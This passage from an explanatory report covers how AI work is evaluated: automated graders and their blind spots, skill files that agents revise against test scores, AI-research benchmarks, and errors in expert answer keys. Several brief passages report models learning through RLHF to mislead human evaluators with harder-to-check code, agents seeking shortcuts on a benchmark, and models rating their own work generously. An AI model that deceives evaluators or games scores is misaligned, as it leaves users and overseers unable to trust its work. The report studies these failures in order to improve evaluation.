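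High agreement can hide missed errors in human review too. Two people independently labeled 80 of the conversations and agreed on 90% of them. But one found defects in 15 conversations and the other in nine, with only eight in common.

A developer who knows how often a grader misses errors can correct for it. The Rogan–Gladen formula, which epidemiologists developed for screening tests, estimates the true error rate as

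(share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

where sensitivity is the share of faulty work that the grader flags and specificity is the share of sound work that it approves. The lenient grader flags 2% of the memos, with a sensitivity of 20% and a specificity of 98.9%. The formula gives the correct error rate of 5%. However, the developer needs experts' verdicts to measure sensitivity and specificity. And if a grader flags nothing at all, as in the batch of 100 coffee orders, the formula can't recover the true rate.

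### What the grader gets to see

Some errors can't be detected from the finished work alone. In an example from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The AI system retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't contain the answer. A grader given only this reply found nothing wrong in three attempts. When it was also given the passages, it found that one of them listed a price of $100 to $300 per square foot.

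Kumar and colleagues tested three graders, with and without the source material, on claims that people had already checked. Without the source, the graders' balanced accuracy was 57 to 59%, about the same as the lenient grader's in the table above. With the source, it was 78 to 80%. For this kind of checking, giving a grader the right documents improves accuracy more than switching to a more expensive one, even though the most expensive grader cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest.

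The grader doesn't need every document in full. In one test, a grader given only the most relevant 11% of the source found 98% of the errors it found with the full source. Adding other material can make the grader less precise. When it was given a correct reference summary along with a news article, it lost 82% of the precision it had gained from the article, perhaps because it treated acceptable differences from the reference as errors. Reference answers did help with questions that have a single right answer.

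Bad feedback can also make work worse. Kumar and colleagues had small models revise their answers using a grader's comments, then used a program to check whether the answers followed the user's instructions. The share of requirements met fell from 84% to 70% when the grader couldn't see the instructions. It rose to 87% when the models were only told to revise, and to 90% when they received an exact list of failed requirements. Answers also got worse in a more realistic test, where the grader saw the question but not the source.

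The size of these effects may not carry over to other work. Kumar and colleagues wrote down 83 predictions before running their experiments, and only 32 of the 81 they tested met the numerical target. The basic result is easier to apply. A grader of the trademark memo should also see the contract and Article 53. If the developer doesn't know that Article 53 matters, the grader has to find it.

### Graders that look things up

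*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes graders that gather evidence before giving a verdict, by running code, opening files, querying databases or searching the web. Such a grader could check a recommended drug dose against current prescribing information, or open a cited paper to see whether it supports a claim. Under the survey's definition of agent-as-a-judge, at least one step must gather evidence, check a particular point, or reconsider a judgement in light of another check, so asking several models for an overall score and taking a vote doesn't qualify.

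Lacking such tools can limit which tasks a grader can assess. OpenAI's *GDPval* grader could run Python but had no internet access, and this and other technical limits made it unsuitable for 12 of the 220 tasks. Tool use is still rare in medicine, where only six of the 134 studies in the larger medical review gave the grader retrieved evidence.

You et al. compared five of these graders on three benchmarks and found uneven gains. The benchmarks mostly test whether a grader picks the same answer as people do, which often doesn't require looking anything up. They may therefore understate the value of tools for checking facts. A fairer test would plant errors that only a search could reveal and count how many the grader finds.

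Tools also work best when the grader knows what to check. A grader can look up a citation to the wrong statute, but if a memo never mentions cancellation, nothing in it prompts a search for Article 53. Searching beforehand for the usual risks of a trademark licence could help the grader catch some of these omissions.

### How many expert verdicts a grader can save

Developers can combine a few expert verdicts with many cheap ones from an automated grader. Suppose the grader approves 72% of 100,000 memos. Lawyers read a random 500 and approve 62% of them, while the grader approves 70% of the same 500. The grader's approval rate is 8 points too high on this sample, so the corrected estimate for all the memos is 64%. This estimate is more precise than one based on the 500 expert verdicts alone if the grader's verdicts are closely related to the lawyers'.

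Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much this can save. With an unlimited supply of grader verdicts, the number of expert verdicts needed for the same precision falls at best to a fraction

1 − ρ²

of the original number, where ρ is the correlation between the grader's scores and the experts'. They proved that if the grader is no more accurate than the model being tested, ρ² can't exceed one half. The grader can therefore save at most half the expert verdicts.

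It usually saves less. If a model's answers and a grader's verdicts are both right 80% of the time, the best possible grader never approves a wrong answer but rejects a quarter of the right ones. That makes ρ² 0.375, so 625 expert verdicts combined with the grader's give as precise an estimate as 1,000 expert verdicts alone. In experiments, Dorner and colleagues saw savings of more than half only when the strongest models of the time judged much weaker ones.

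High agreement doesn't remove the need for correction. If a grader agrees with experts 85% of the time, its errors could all favour one model, making it look 15 points better than it is, and all count against another, making it look 15 points worse. In the worst case, the grader could rank two models wrongly even if their true scores were almost 30 points apart, and leading models often differ by only a few points.

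The limit of one half depends on several assumptions. Each piece of work must count as simply good or bad, and the method must give an unbiased estimate, one that is right on average. Most importantly, the grader must be no more accurate than the model. That may not hold when checking is easier than producing, or when the grader has a reference answer or source that the model lacked. If a model is right 40% of the time and a grader is right 90% of the time, the grader could save up to two-thirds of the expert verdicts. The result also applies only to measuring a model's quality, so it doesn't set a minimum number of expert verdicts for training one.

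A later method, from *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026), allows a small bias in the estimate to make it less sensitive to chance. It uses a small set of expert verdicts to work out a plausible range for the grader's error rates, then rules out estimates that would need error rates outside that range. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods. Grouping the work by the grader's confidence brought the reduction to about 30% compared with the best alternative, roughly what a developer would gain from 40% more expert verdicts. The gains were largest when there were few expert verdicts. These methods all treat the experts' verdicts as correct, so they can't reveal an error that the experts also missed.

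## What systems achieve when they improve against an outside score

A skill file does not change the model's parameters. Researchers can therefore give the same model a file written by an expert, a file it wrote unaided, or a file it revised after seeing test results, and compare how much work it gets right with each.

### Files by experts and files by agents

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 87 tasks for *SkillsBench* from eight fields, including finance, office work, natural science and software engineering. They estimate that 81 of the tasks would take a specialist at least an hour without AI, and that 28 would take more than four hours. Each task consists of instructions written by a person, the files to work on, a reference solution and a program that tests the result. The agent sees only the instructions and the files.

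The tasks also come with skill files, which contributors took from public collections or wrote from their own experience. Each file must teach a class of problems rather than solve a particular one. Software rejects any file that contains the task's filenames, special numbers or expected outputs, and the instructions never tell the agent which file to use. Without these rules, the experts' files could have given the agent the answers.

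The experts' files raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5% across 18 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent. On three of these combinations, Li and colleagues also had the agent write its own files, then do the task with only those.

| Agent | No file | Its own file | Expert's file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
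| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The experts' files raised scores by 18 to 25 points, while the agents' own files lowered them by 8 to 12. Li and colleagues read the records of these runs and found that some agents never opened the files they had written, some spent so much effort writing them that they had too little left for the task, and some wrote confident but wrong instructions. Only the wrong instructions point to missing knowledge, so the drop in scores makes the models look less knowledgeable than they were.

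Other tests found smaller effects. Files that GPT-6 Luna wrote for itself lowered its pass rate from 45.5% to 42.9%, and such files made almost no difference for Claude Opus 4.6. The safer conclusion is that a file written without feedback doesn't help.

The benchmark probably somewhat overstates how useful experts' files would be on ordinary work, because its organisers rejected tasks on which the files made no measurable difference. The benefit was 28.8 points in natural science, 14.2 in finance and 9.7 in mathematics. Li and colleagues suggest that files help most where a model has seen few descriptions of the procedure in training.

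### Revising a file after seeing the results

In October 2026, agents did better than the experts' files. Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill∞*, started each task with a template that contained no advice specific to it. GPT-6 Luna then improved the file as follows:

1. An agent attempts a practice version of the task with the current file, and a program tests the result.
2. Another agent, which runs on the same model, reads the record of the attempt to find out what went wrong. It can also read the practice task's tests and reference solution.
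3. This agent writes one or two revised files, and the system scores them.
4. A reviewer that hasn't seen the agent's reasoning rejects revisions that change nothing of substance, that agents never open, or that nobody could use as written.
5. The agent chooses which version to build on, or stops. It can try up to four revisions for each task.

The finished file then goes to a new agent, which attempts the real SkillsBench task five times. The practice versions came from an earlier system, described in *SkillEvolver* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Their data and filenames differ from those of the real tasks, and sometimes their subject does too, but the test format and the shape of the output are the same. A file of memorised practice answers would therefore fail, but one that explains what this kind of test checks would still help.

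One task was to export the parts of a three-dimensional scene as separate files. With the template, the agent failed every time. It exported all 60 individual parts correctly, but a file that combined several of them was badly misplaced, with an error of 103 against a limit of 0.0002. The revising agent read the program that had produced the correct answers and found that the program used different rules for grouping parts and converting their coordinates. It added both rules to the skill file, along with a script that applied them, and the agent then passed on all five attempts. An agent that judged its own work might well have stopped at the 60 correct parts and missed the error in the combined file.

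Over 83 tasks, the revised files gave a pass rate of 60.7%, compared with 56.4% for the experts' files. The results varied a good deal by field:

| Field (number of tasks) | No file | Expert's file | Revised file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (5) | 36.0% | 40.0% | 92.0% |
| Media (9) | 55.6% | 68.9% | 84.4% |
| Software engineering (14) | 40.0% | 47.1% | 65.7% |
| Industrial systems (11) | 23.6% | 41.8% | 47.3% |
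| Office work (14) | 68.6% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| Natural science (14) | 50.0% | 67.1% | 57.1% |
| Cybersecurity (7) | 51.4% | 68.6% | 51.4% |
| Finance (9) | 28.9% | 37.8% | 26.7% |
| All (83) | 45.5% | 56.4% | 60.7% |

The five mathematics tasks account for about 3.1 points of the revised files' 4.3-point lead. But when Tao and colleagues repeated the test with an older model, GPT-5.6 Luna, the revised files led by 5.3 points, and mathematics contributed less than a point of that.

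In finance and cybersecurity, the revised files did no better than having no file, although in finance the older model did slightly better with the revised files than with the experts'. Natural science was the only field where the experts' files did best in all three set-ups that Tao and colleagues tried. Zhang and colleagues found that, in the earlier system, experts' files usually did better on tasks with highly specialised conventions or notation. An agent can see that it failed a test on such a task but may not be able to work out the convention.

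### What the test results contributed

The files that helped came from agents that saw how their attempts scored, but those agents also did more work than the ones that wrote a file unaided. A fairer comparison is with SkillCreator, an Anthropic tool that Zhang and colleagues adapted to run without people. It had the same practice tasks, could read their tests and reference solutions, and also tried out and revised its files. But a model graded those attempts, whereas SkillEvolver used the real tests. With Claude Opus 4.6, SkillCreator's files reached 33.9%, 4 points better than no file. SkillEvolver's reached 48.2% after one round and 56.9% after two, compared with 43.6% for the experts' files.

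The two systems also differ in other ways. For example, SkillEvolver has four agents try deliberately different approaches and compares the ones that pass with the ones that fail. *FreeEvolve* (2026) better isolates the effect of seeing results. It starts from a file that tells an agent how to improve other agents' skill files. A model wrote one new version of this file without seeing any results, and another version came from runs in which the system could see them. The version that used results did better in every environment.

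Based on these experiments, the outside score is the most likely reason for the improvement. But the agents in *Skill∞* and *SkillEvolver* could also read the tests for the practice tasks, and sometimes the answers. The exporter script came from reading an answer program. In professional work, this would be like giving an agent a lawyer's model memo on a similar licence as well as a mark for its own memo.

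Nobody graded the agents' files in Skill∞, but people had built the tests that produced the score. The tasks came from 400 submissions by 142 contributors, and a reviewer spent at least half an hour on each submission that passed the automatic checks. Once the tests existed, Zhang and colleagues spent an average of $3.92 per task, including the final test. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs reliable automatic verifiers, and they keep the scoring where the agents can't change it.

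The comparison with experts also favors the agents. The experts wrote each file for a whole class of problems and couldn't revise it after seeing an agent fail, whereas the agents tuned a separate file to each task and knew what its tests looked like. An expert who could read the same failed attempts might have written a much better file, but neither team tested this.

Skill∞ also revised the instructions that its agents follow when they revise files, which raised the final pass rate from 55.9% to 60.7%. The original instructions told an agent to accept a revision that tied the previous file's score if it addressed a known fault. The new ones tell the agent to accept it only if the record of the attempt shows progress on that fault. As a result, agents accepted 54% of tied revisions instead of 83%. The evidence for this stricter standard still came from tests that the system hadn't written.

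Allowing more revisions also helped. On a subset of tasks, the pass rate was 12.5% without a file, 47.5% after one revision and 82.5% when the agent could try eight. Tao and colleagues chose tasks on which revision was already known to work, so the results are weak evidence about tasks where it had failed.

### AI research as a test case

AI research is a kind of knowledge work well suited to self-improvement, because many of its results can be measured numerically, such as a model's accuracy or speed. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) describes a test of how well agents can do AI research. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. The benchmark comes from Scale AI, which sells expert data and so has an interest in showing that models still have much to learn.

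About 60 AI researchers contributed 45 tasks, from choosing training data to making a model run faster. The agent receives a working solution and can use up to 12 hours of computing on an H100, a chip for training AI. It can run a validation script any number of times to measure its progress. The final score comes from a hidden test, so an agent gains nothing by merely tuning its solution to the script.

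The score is the share of the possible improvement that the agent achieves:

score = (agent's result − starting result) / (best possible result − starting result)

In one task, the starting solution solves 11% of problems. An agent that reaches 74% gains 63 of the 89 points available, so it scores 71%. An agent that makes the solution worse gets a negative score.

The best of 13 models, GPT-6.2 Astra, averaged 29.7%, and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 27.4%. On pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, no model averaged more than 6.2%. Yi and Gosai report that agents stopped early, tested the wrong ideas and looked for shortcuts. They conclude that recursive self-improvement hasn't arrived.

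The scores don't fully support that conclusion. A score of 100% means the theoretical best result, which may be impossible to reach, so 29.7% could be more or less than a human researcher would manage with the same time and computing power. The problem is worst in pre-training if the best possible result is a loss of zero, because a model could then score 100% only by predicting every word of a text with certainty. The reviewers also kept only tasks that were still hard for leading models. The scores are more useful for tracking progress. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released about a month before GPT-6.2 Astra, averaged 24.9%.

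The scores also fit poorly with one report from inside OpenAI. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), researchers there said that Codex, the company's coding agent, helped produce key insights about pre-training for GPT-6.2 Astra. For GPT-6 Astra, they credited the ideas they discussed to people. But an agent can contribute to a discovery while working with researchers and still do badly when it has to choose every experiment itself.

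### What OpenAI's researchers still correct

OpenAI has estimated how often its agents complete the tasks its researchers give them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share they completed without human help rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) also reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models.

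Better models may explain only part of the rise, because researchers may also have learned which tasks to hand over. The figures also depend on how OpenAI identifies success. For the earlier estimates in its *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, OpenAI had an AI agent classify the outcomes and left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. If those sessions were often unnoticed failures, the true success rate was lower than reported.

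People were also involved in much of the successful work. In the months before the September post, researchers had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI wrote that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to release a system. High-level planning made up very little of the agents' output. In November, researchers still criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop", though one had "no confidence" that people would keep having better ideas than the agents.

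A success rate of 46% may save a lot of time or none, depending on how long it takes to check the work. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour. If the researcher checks every attempt and redoes the failures, the average time is

0.5 + 0.54 × 3 = 2.1 hours

which saves about 53 minutes. At the March success rate of 23%, the saving would have been about 11 minutes. But if checking takes an hour and a half, the agent saves nothing even at 46%. Faster checking can therefore be worth as much as a better agent. Watching a training run suits agents partly because a researcher can confirm most alarms by looking at a graph.

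AI-generated mathematics still needs checking. On 6 October, OpenAI released results from an internal model, including formal versions of many proofs. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument on which other work depended. It revised fourteen more that same day. The Rundown AI suggests that a surge in AI research could similarly require laboratories to spend more of their time on review and replication.

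### Speed and friction

Nathan Lambert, who wrote *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argues that AI does help researchers build better AI, but that friction makes each round of self-improvement yield less than a simple feedback loop would suggest.

Some of the friction is easy to see in OpenAI's account. New ideas, code, experiments and bug fixes all have to succeed before a model improves, and a failure at any step can hold up the rest. As agents take over some tasks, the ones that are hardest to automate fill more of the researchers' time. Experiments also have to wait for computing power, however quickly an agent writes the code. If agents make a share f of the work s times faster and leave the rest unchanged, the overall speed-up is

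1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If agents do half the work on a project ten times faster, the whole project is only 1.8 times faster. Even if they did that half instantly, the project would be only twice as fast. To make it 3.6 times faster, they would have to do 80% of the work ten times faster.

The best outside estimate of the speed-up comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic between August and October 2026. It looked at internal data on models, staff and computing, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, and was confident that faster growth in computing power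 did not explain it.

The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. The study also had no control group, and outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

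By Anthropic's count, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad request while a person supervised. This measure is harder to interpret than a fully outside score because it relies partly on Claude's own ratings, and models tend to rate their own work generously.

Lambert's argument is consistent with a speed-up of about two, but it doesn't show how long the friction will last. Some of it is already disappearing. At OpenAI, researchers now post fewer questions in a main internal channel for technical help, and one team has stopped holding sessions to help colleagues with their experiments. Lorica also reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If agents become good at choosing ideas and checking results,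 they will speed up a larger share of the work, and the formula's limit will rise.

### Whether the gains reach work that nobody scores

All of these gains are on tasks that someone has found a way to score. SkillsBench accepts only tasks that a program can mark as passed or failed, so it can include filling in a form or finding fraudulent invoices, but not deciding whether a client should settle. METR's estimate likewise comes largely from tasks with clear answers.

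Skills learned on scored tasks sometimes carry over to other tasks. In *Absolute Zero*, practice on programs improved a model's mathematics. The improved instructions in Skill∞ helped with tasks in several fields, although the practice tasks used to revise them seem to have included the three-dimensional scene, so not all of the 83 tasks were new to the system. *FreeEvolve* tested its improved instructions in new environments without revising them further. Instructions developed jointly on two environments improved every result reported for the new ones, which suggests that varied practice helps. But the researchers could measure these gains only because the new tasks also had scores.

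The results are less encouraging when judges look beyond the score. For example, judges who saw only the answers preferred Mahmoud and colleagues' original model to the one trained on rubrics.

Zhang and colleagues report the clearest example of failed transfer. Their agent practised on a medical intake form and then had to fill in a form for a small claims court in California. The instructions in its file were to complete only the fields mentioned in the case description and leave the rest empty. This was right for the medical form, but on the court form the applicant must tick "no" for certain subjects if the description doesn't mention them. The agent left those boxes blank and failed all five attempts. Without the file, it had passed every attempt at the practice task.

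Most of what the agent learned from the file carried over. It still passed 43 of the 47 checks because it had learned how to edit the document, tick boxes and keep pages in order. The four failures came from the one rule that holds in medicine but not in court. More practice made this worse because every new attempt was on the same medical form and reinforced the rule.

Without tests for the court form, nobody would have noticed the failure, because a form with four empty boxes looks finished. A skill file for trademark memos could fail in the same way. An agent might tune the file on licences from a country where a licensee's misuse can't endanger the registration, and add an instruction to leave out misuse to keep memos short. Memos for Japanese clients would then omit Article 53, but the firm's scores on the original licences would stay high.

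Revision can also go wrong on the task the agent is practising. In Zhang and colleagues' invoice-fraud task, the agent passed 60% of attempts with the first file and only 40% with the second. It had kept strengthening the rule for the most visible mistake while giving too little attention to a text-matching method that treats "Vendor 1" and "Vendor 11" as the same company. In a presentation-formatting task, it studied what the failed attempts lacked and overlooked that the successful one had centred titles.

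A business can reduce this risk by scoring a few examples of each new kind of work before it relies on a file. This takes far fewer tests than tuning does, but someone has to be able to say what a right answer is. Even experts often can't agree on that for executive decisions like those in *EuroExec*. An agent that revised its advice to suit one executive's scores would partly be learning that executive's taste, and a colleague might well prefer the earlier version.

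## How accurate expert evaluators are

Two lawyers may disagree about the trademark memo because they want different things. One may like how it presses for royalties, while the other would rather not upset the licensee. Neither is mistaken, and rereading the contract won't settle the matter. But if they disagree because one of them has forgotten Article 53, that lawyer is wrong, and seeing the article should end the disagreement.

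Asking more evaluators can correct individual mistakes, but it can't resolve differences in preference. If three lawyers each judge correctly 80% of the time and err independently, their majority verdict is right about 90% of the time. A vote can't correct a mistake that most of them share. And if 60% of lawyers would press for royalties and 40% wouldn't, polling a hundred of them would estimate that split more accurately but wouldn't produce a correct answer. A model trained on the majority verdict would learn the more common preference.

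### How often experts disagree

Most measurements of expert disagreement don't separate mistakes from differences in taste or strategy. In *GDPval*, experts judging work in their own occupations agreed 71% of the time. In *EuroExec*, business experts agreed on which of two answers was better about two-thirds of the time. Taste and strategy matter in such work, so some of this disagreement would remain even if nobody made mistakes.

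It is easier to tell why experts disagree when a question has one right answer. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents 2,500 difficult questions by specialists in many subjects, and reports an expert disagreement rate of 15.4% overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The rate in those three subjects rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to make a question disputed. Differences in values can explain little of this disagreement, because the right answer to a chemistry question doesn't depend on the chemist's preferences.

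Experts may also disagree because they have understood the question differently. For *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) needed lawyers to judge whether passages from human rights cases supported the finding that a state had violated someone's rights. Four legal experts labelled three cases separately, met to resolve their disagreements, and rewrote the instructions, then did the same with nine more cases. Among other things, they had to define more precisely when a passage "supports" a conclusion. Clearer instructions can remove this kind of disagreement without anyone changing their mind about the law.

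### Errors in expert-written answer keys

Answer keys test experts' accuracy more directly than agreement does, because other people can later check them at length.

In 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI systems for scientific research, checked the biology and chemistry answers in Humanity's Last Exam against the published literature and judged about 29% to be wrong or misleading. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the original expert reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to fully check the answer. The exam's own estimate of disagreement in these subjects is lower, so experts also disagree about the number of errors.

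*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a larger revision by researchers at Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops the Qwen models. They accepted 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged, revised 1,143, and couldn't settle whether the other 689 were sound. Some revisions corrected the worked solution, which doesn't affect a model's score, so fewer answers were wrong than these figures suggest. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose original wording or answer had been wrong. Artificial Analysis (2026), which ranks AI models, has since replaced the exam in its index with HLE-Diamond, a refined 1,000-question version.

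Phan and colleagues chose questions in a way that made errors more common. They filtered out questions that leading models could answer, and a question with a wrong answer key nearly always passes that filter. Suppose specialists submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have wrong answer keys, and models correctly answer 90% of the other 950. The filter removes 855 sound questions and keeps 95, along with the 50 faulty ones. About 34% of the remaining questions are faulty, although the specialists got only 5% of their answers wrong.

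*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) didn't filter out problems that AI could solve. Its 50 problems are unpublished research calculations contributed by physicists, and a typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web access, gave the right final answer to 49 of them, at an average cost of less than $3.

They had initially marked several more of Astra's answers as wrong, but when they went back to the physicists who had written the problems, they found subtle errors in the physicists' own solutions. Astra was right in every case. The physicists were working in their own specialities, often adapting a calculation they had already published, so neither haste nor unfamiliarity obviously explains the errors. If those solutions had served as an answer key in training, Astra would have lost reward for correct answers, as happened with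 the faulty database queries that Zhu and Kang corrected.

Chandra and colleagues rechecked the experts' solutions because Astra disagreed with them. If Astra and a physicist had made the same mistake, the researchers would have missed it and counted the wrong answer as correct.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a larger audit, has the same problem. It examined 250 physics questions, drawn from four benchmarks, for which graders had rejected every answer from GPT-5.6 Sol. Physicists traced 143 of these failures to a faulty question or reference answer, 95 to the grader, and only 12 to the model. Many of the grader's errors came from programs that failed to match equivalent expressions, such as P/(3√6) and √6P/18. The physicists could see the model's responses, which may have swayed them in close cases.

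On two other benchmarks, CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, the physicists reviewed every question in their sample, not just those the model had failed, so their results are better estimates of how often experts' materials contain faults. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* also reports a full review of FrontierMath, a set of hard problems that mathematicians wrote and vetted.

| Benchmark | Questions reviewed | Questions with faults |
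|---|---|---|
| CMT-Benchmark (condensed matter physics) | 50 | 60% |
| CritPt (research physics) | 56 | 38% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 350 | 42% |

These faults include unclear questions as well as wrong answers. One CritPt question asked for an energy without stating a convention that changes the result by a factor of four. Its author presumably had a convention in mind and didn't notice that they had left it out. Experts can easily make this mistake when writing a rubric or an exam for a model, because they already know the missing information.

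Answer keys that come from real outcomes can be wrong too. Namazov and colleagues checked two older datasets of decisions by the European Court of Human Rights. One labeled 5,263 cases as having no violation, but only 22% of them had ended with that finding. In many of the others, the court had declined to consider the complaint, and in some it had found a violation in words that the dataset's keyword search missed. In the other dataset, about 4% of the cases labeled as no violation were wrong. A developer who trains a model on past court decisions therefore needs a lawyer to check how the labels were made, even if no lawyer grades the model's answers.

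### Evaluators and persuasive answers

Evaluators in RLHF usually have no answer key to check their judgments against. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) tested how RLHF affects evaluators' accuracy, using programming problems and questions about long texts, all with known answers. People judged a model's answers from before and after RLHF, with roughly three to ten minutes for each answer.

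Wen and colleagues used a standard training method, whereas earlier experiments had produced misleading models by using rewards designed to be hacked. The training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and 18.3 points on the programming problems.

The programs became harder to check. They were less readable and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for. Some were partly wrong but still passed every test the evaluators had written. An evaluator who relied on a few familiar signs of bad code would have found the trained model's work more convincing, even though it was no more likely to be right.

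These evaluators had little time, and the models are now old, so the figures don't predict how often a lawyer with several hours to check would miss a current model's errors. But a model can learn to exploit a person's blind spots, just as it can a reward model's. A lawyer who skims memos for missing clauses and wrong citations would train the model to get those right, but wouldn't penalize it for an omission like Article 53.

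### Checking with a model's help

One response is to give evaluators a model that points out possible errors. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) compared CriticGPT, which OpenAI trained to critique code, with contractors paid to review code. For naturally occurring errors in a model's code, evaluators preferred the model critics' comments to people's in 63% of cases.

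The comparison between people, models and teams came out as follows:

| Who checked the code | Bugs caught | Invented bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors alone | Fewer than the model | Not compared here |
| Model alone | More than the contractors | More than the team |
| Contractors with the model | About as many as the model | Fewer than the model |

The contractors therefore helped the team mainly by rejecting false alarms, and added little to the number of bugs caught. The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless", although most of those tasks didn't involve code.

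Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, used a similar division of labour on FrontierMath in 2026. In May, it reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and said it believed most of the flags were valid. People then reviewed the dataset thoroughly. The version released in June corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which make up the 42% in the table above. That share is higher than the third first flagged, so the later review must have found more faults, though some of them may have been less serious. Mathematicians had already vetted these problems once without the model's help.

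An evaluator who has a model's help may rely on it too much. McAleese and colleagues warn that a bug invented by the model can mislead people into a mistake they would otherwise have avoided. An evaluator may also stop looking for errors that the model hasn't mentioned. Suppose a lawyer reading alone finds 60% of the serious faults in a set of memos, a model finds 70%, and each is equally likely to find a fault whether or not the other does. Together they would find 88% of the faults, but if the lawyer checked only what the model had reported, they would find at most 70%.

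- If the lawyer reads every memo before seeing the model's comments, and they combine their findings, they catch 88% of the faults.
- If the lawyer reads only the model's comments and wrongly dismisses one valid comment in ten, they catch 63%.

In the second case, the lawyer does hardly any better than when working alone, and worse than the model. The CriticGPT result looks more like this case than the first, since the teams caught no more bugs than the model. The contractors may have relied on the critic's comments, or the critic may already have found nearly every bug they could find. The published comparison doesn't show which.

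Zhai and colleagues used a procedure that guards against over-reliance on models. Two teams of experts independently proposed repairs to each faulty question. Models could suggest further repairs, but only as supporting evidence, and another group of experts made the final decision. Zhai and colleagues also found that models' confidence was strongly associated with faults in the questions and answers. A developer could use that confidence to choose which questions experts should recheck, instead of asking them to review all questions equally.

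### Which errors experts still catch

Whether an expert's verdict improves a training signal depends on how accurate the model already is. Suppose an expert's answers to research calculations are wrong 10% of the time and a model's are wrong 2% of the time, with independent errors. When only one of them is right, it is the model about 84% of the time, so overruling the model would usually replace a right answer with a wrong one. If the model is right only 54% of the time, as DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was on TheoPhysEval with web access, the expert is right in 88% of the cases where only one of them is.

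For well-defined calculations, then, a single expert's verdict on the strongest models is now likely to add noise. The expert is more useful for examining disagreements, as the physicists did with Astra. Either side may be wrong, and each answer takes longer to examine, but there are far fewer of them.

Expert evaluators are still useful when an answer is correct in itself but doesn't fit the question. Ansari, Sun and colleagues examined 45 questions that GPT-5.6 Sol still missed after the corrections. In one, it found the three quantities it needed but added their reciprocals instead. In another, it applied a rule about an exploding projectile's centre of mass to fragments that could land at different times. On TheoPhysEval, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 both used five-dimensional formulas on a four-dimensional problem, an error that Chandra and colleagues say a human expert would have noticed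 at once. A memo that applies another country's trademark rules to a Japanese licence contains the same kind of mistake, which a lawyer who knows both systems is well placed to catch.

Some of the errors that people catch best require no expertise. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google gave models simple tasks such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The top five models got 96% to 98% of individual attempts right, but averaged 85.8% on a stricter measure that required consistent success on related versions of a task. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across the models tested, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. A human assistant comparing a model's summary with a scanned form or a chart could catch such errors more cheaply than a lawyer.

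Experts also choose what is worth doing. Chandra and colleagues report, from experience rather than measurement, that agents asked to suggest new physics problems dwell on details people would consider uninteresting, and that agents are poor at switching to an easier, equally interesting problem when the original proves too hard. They also note that physicists themselves are far from a consensus about which problems are interesting. Such a judgment shows a developer what one expert values. For the trademark memo, the client's preference matters most, so asking the client whether to press for royalties is much better than relying on a second lawyer's opinion.

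## What expert evaluation costs and whether there will be enough experts

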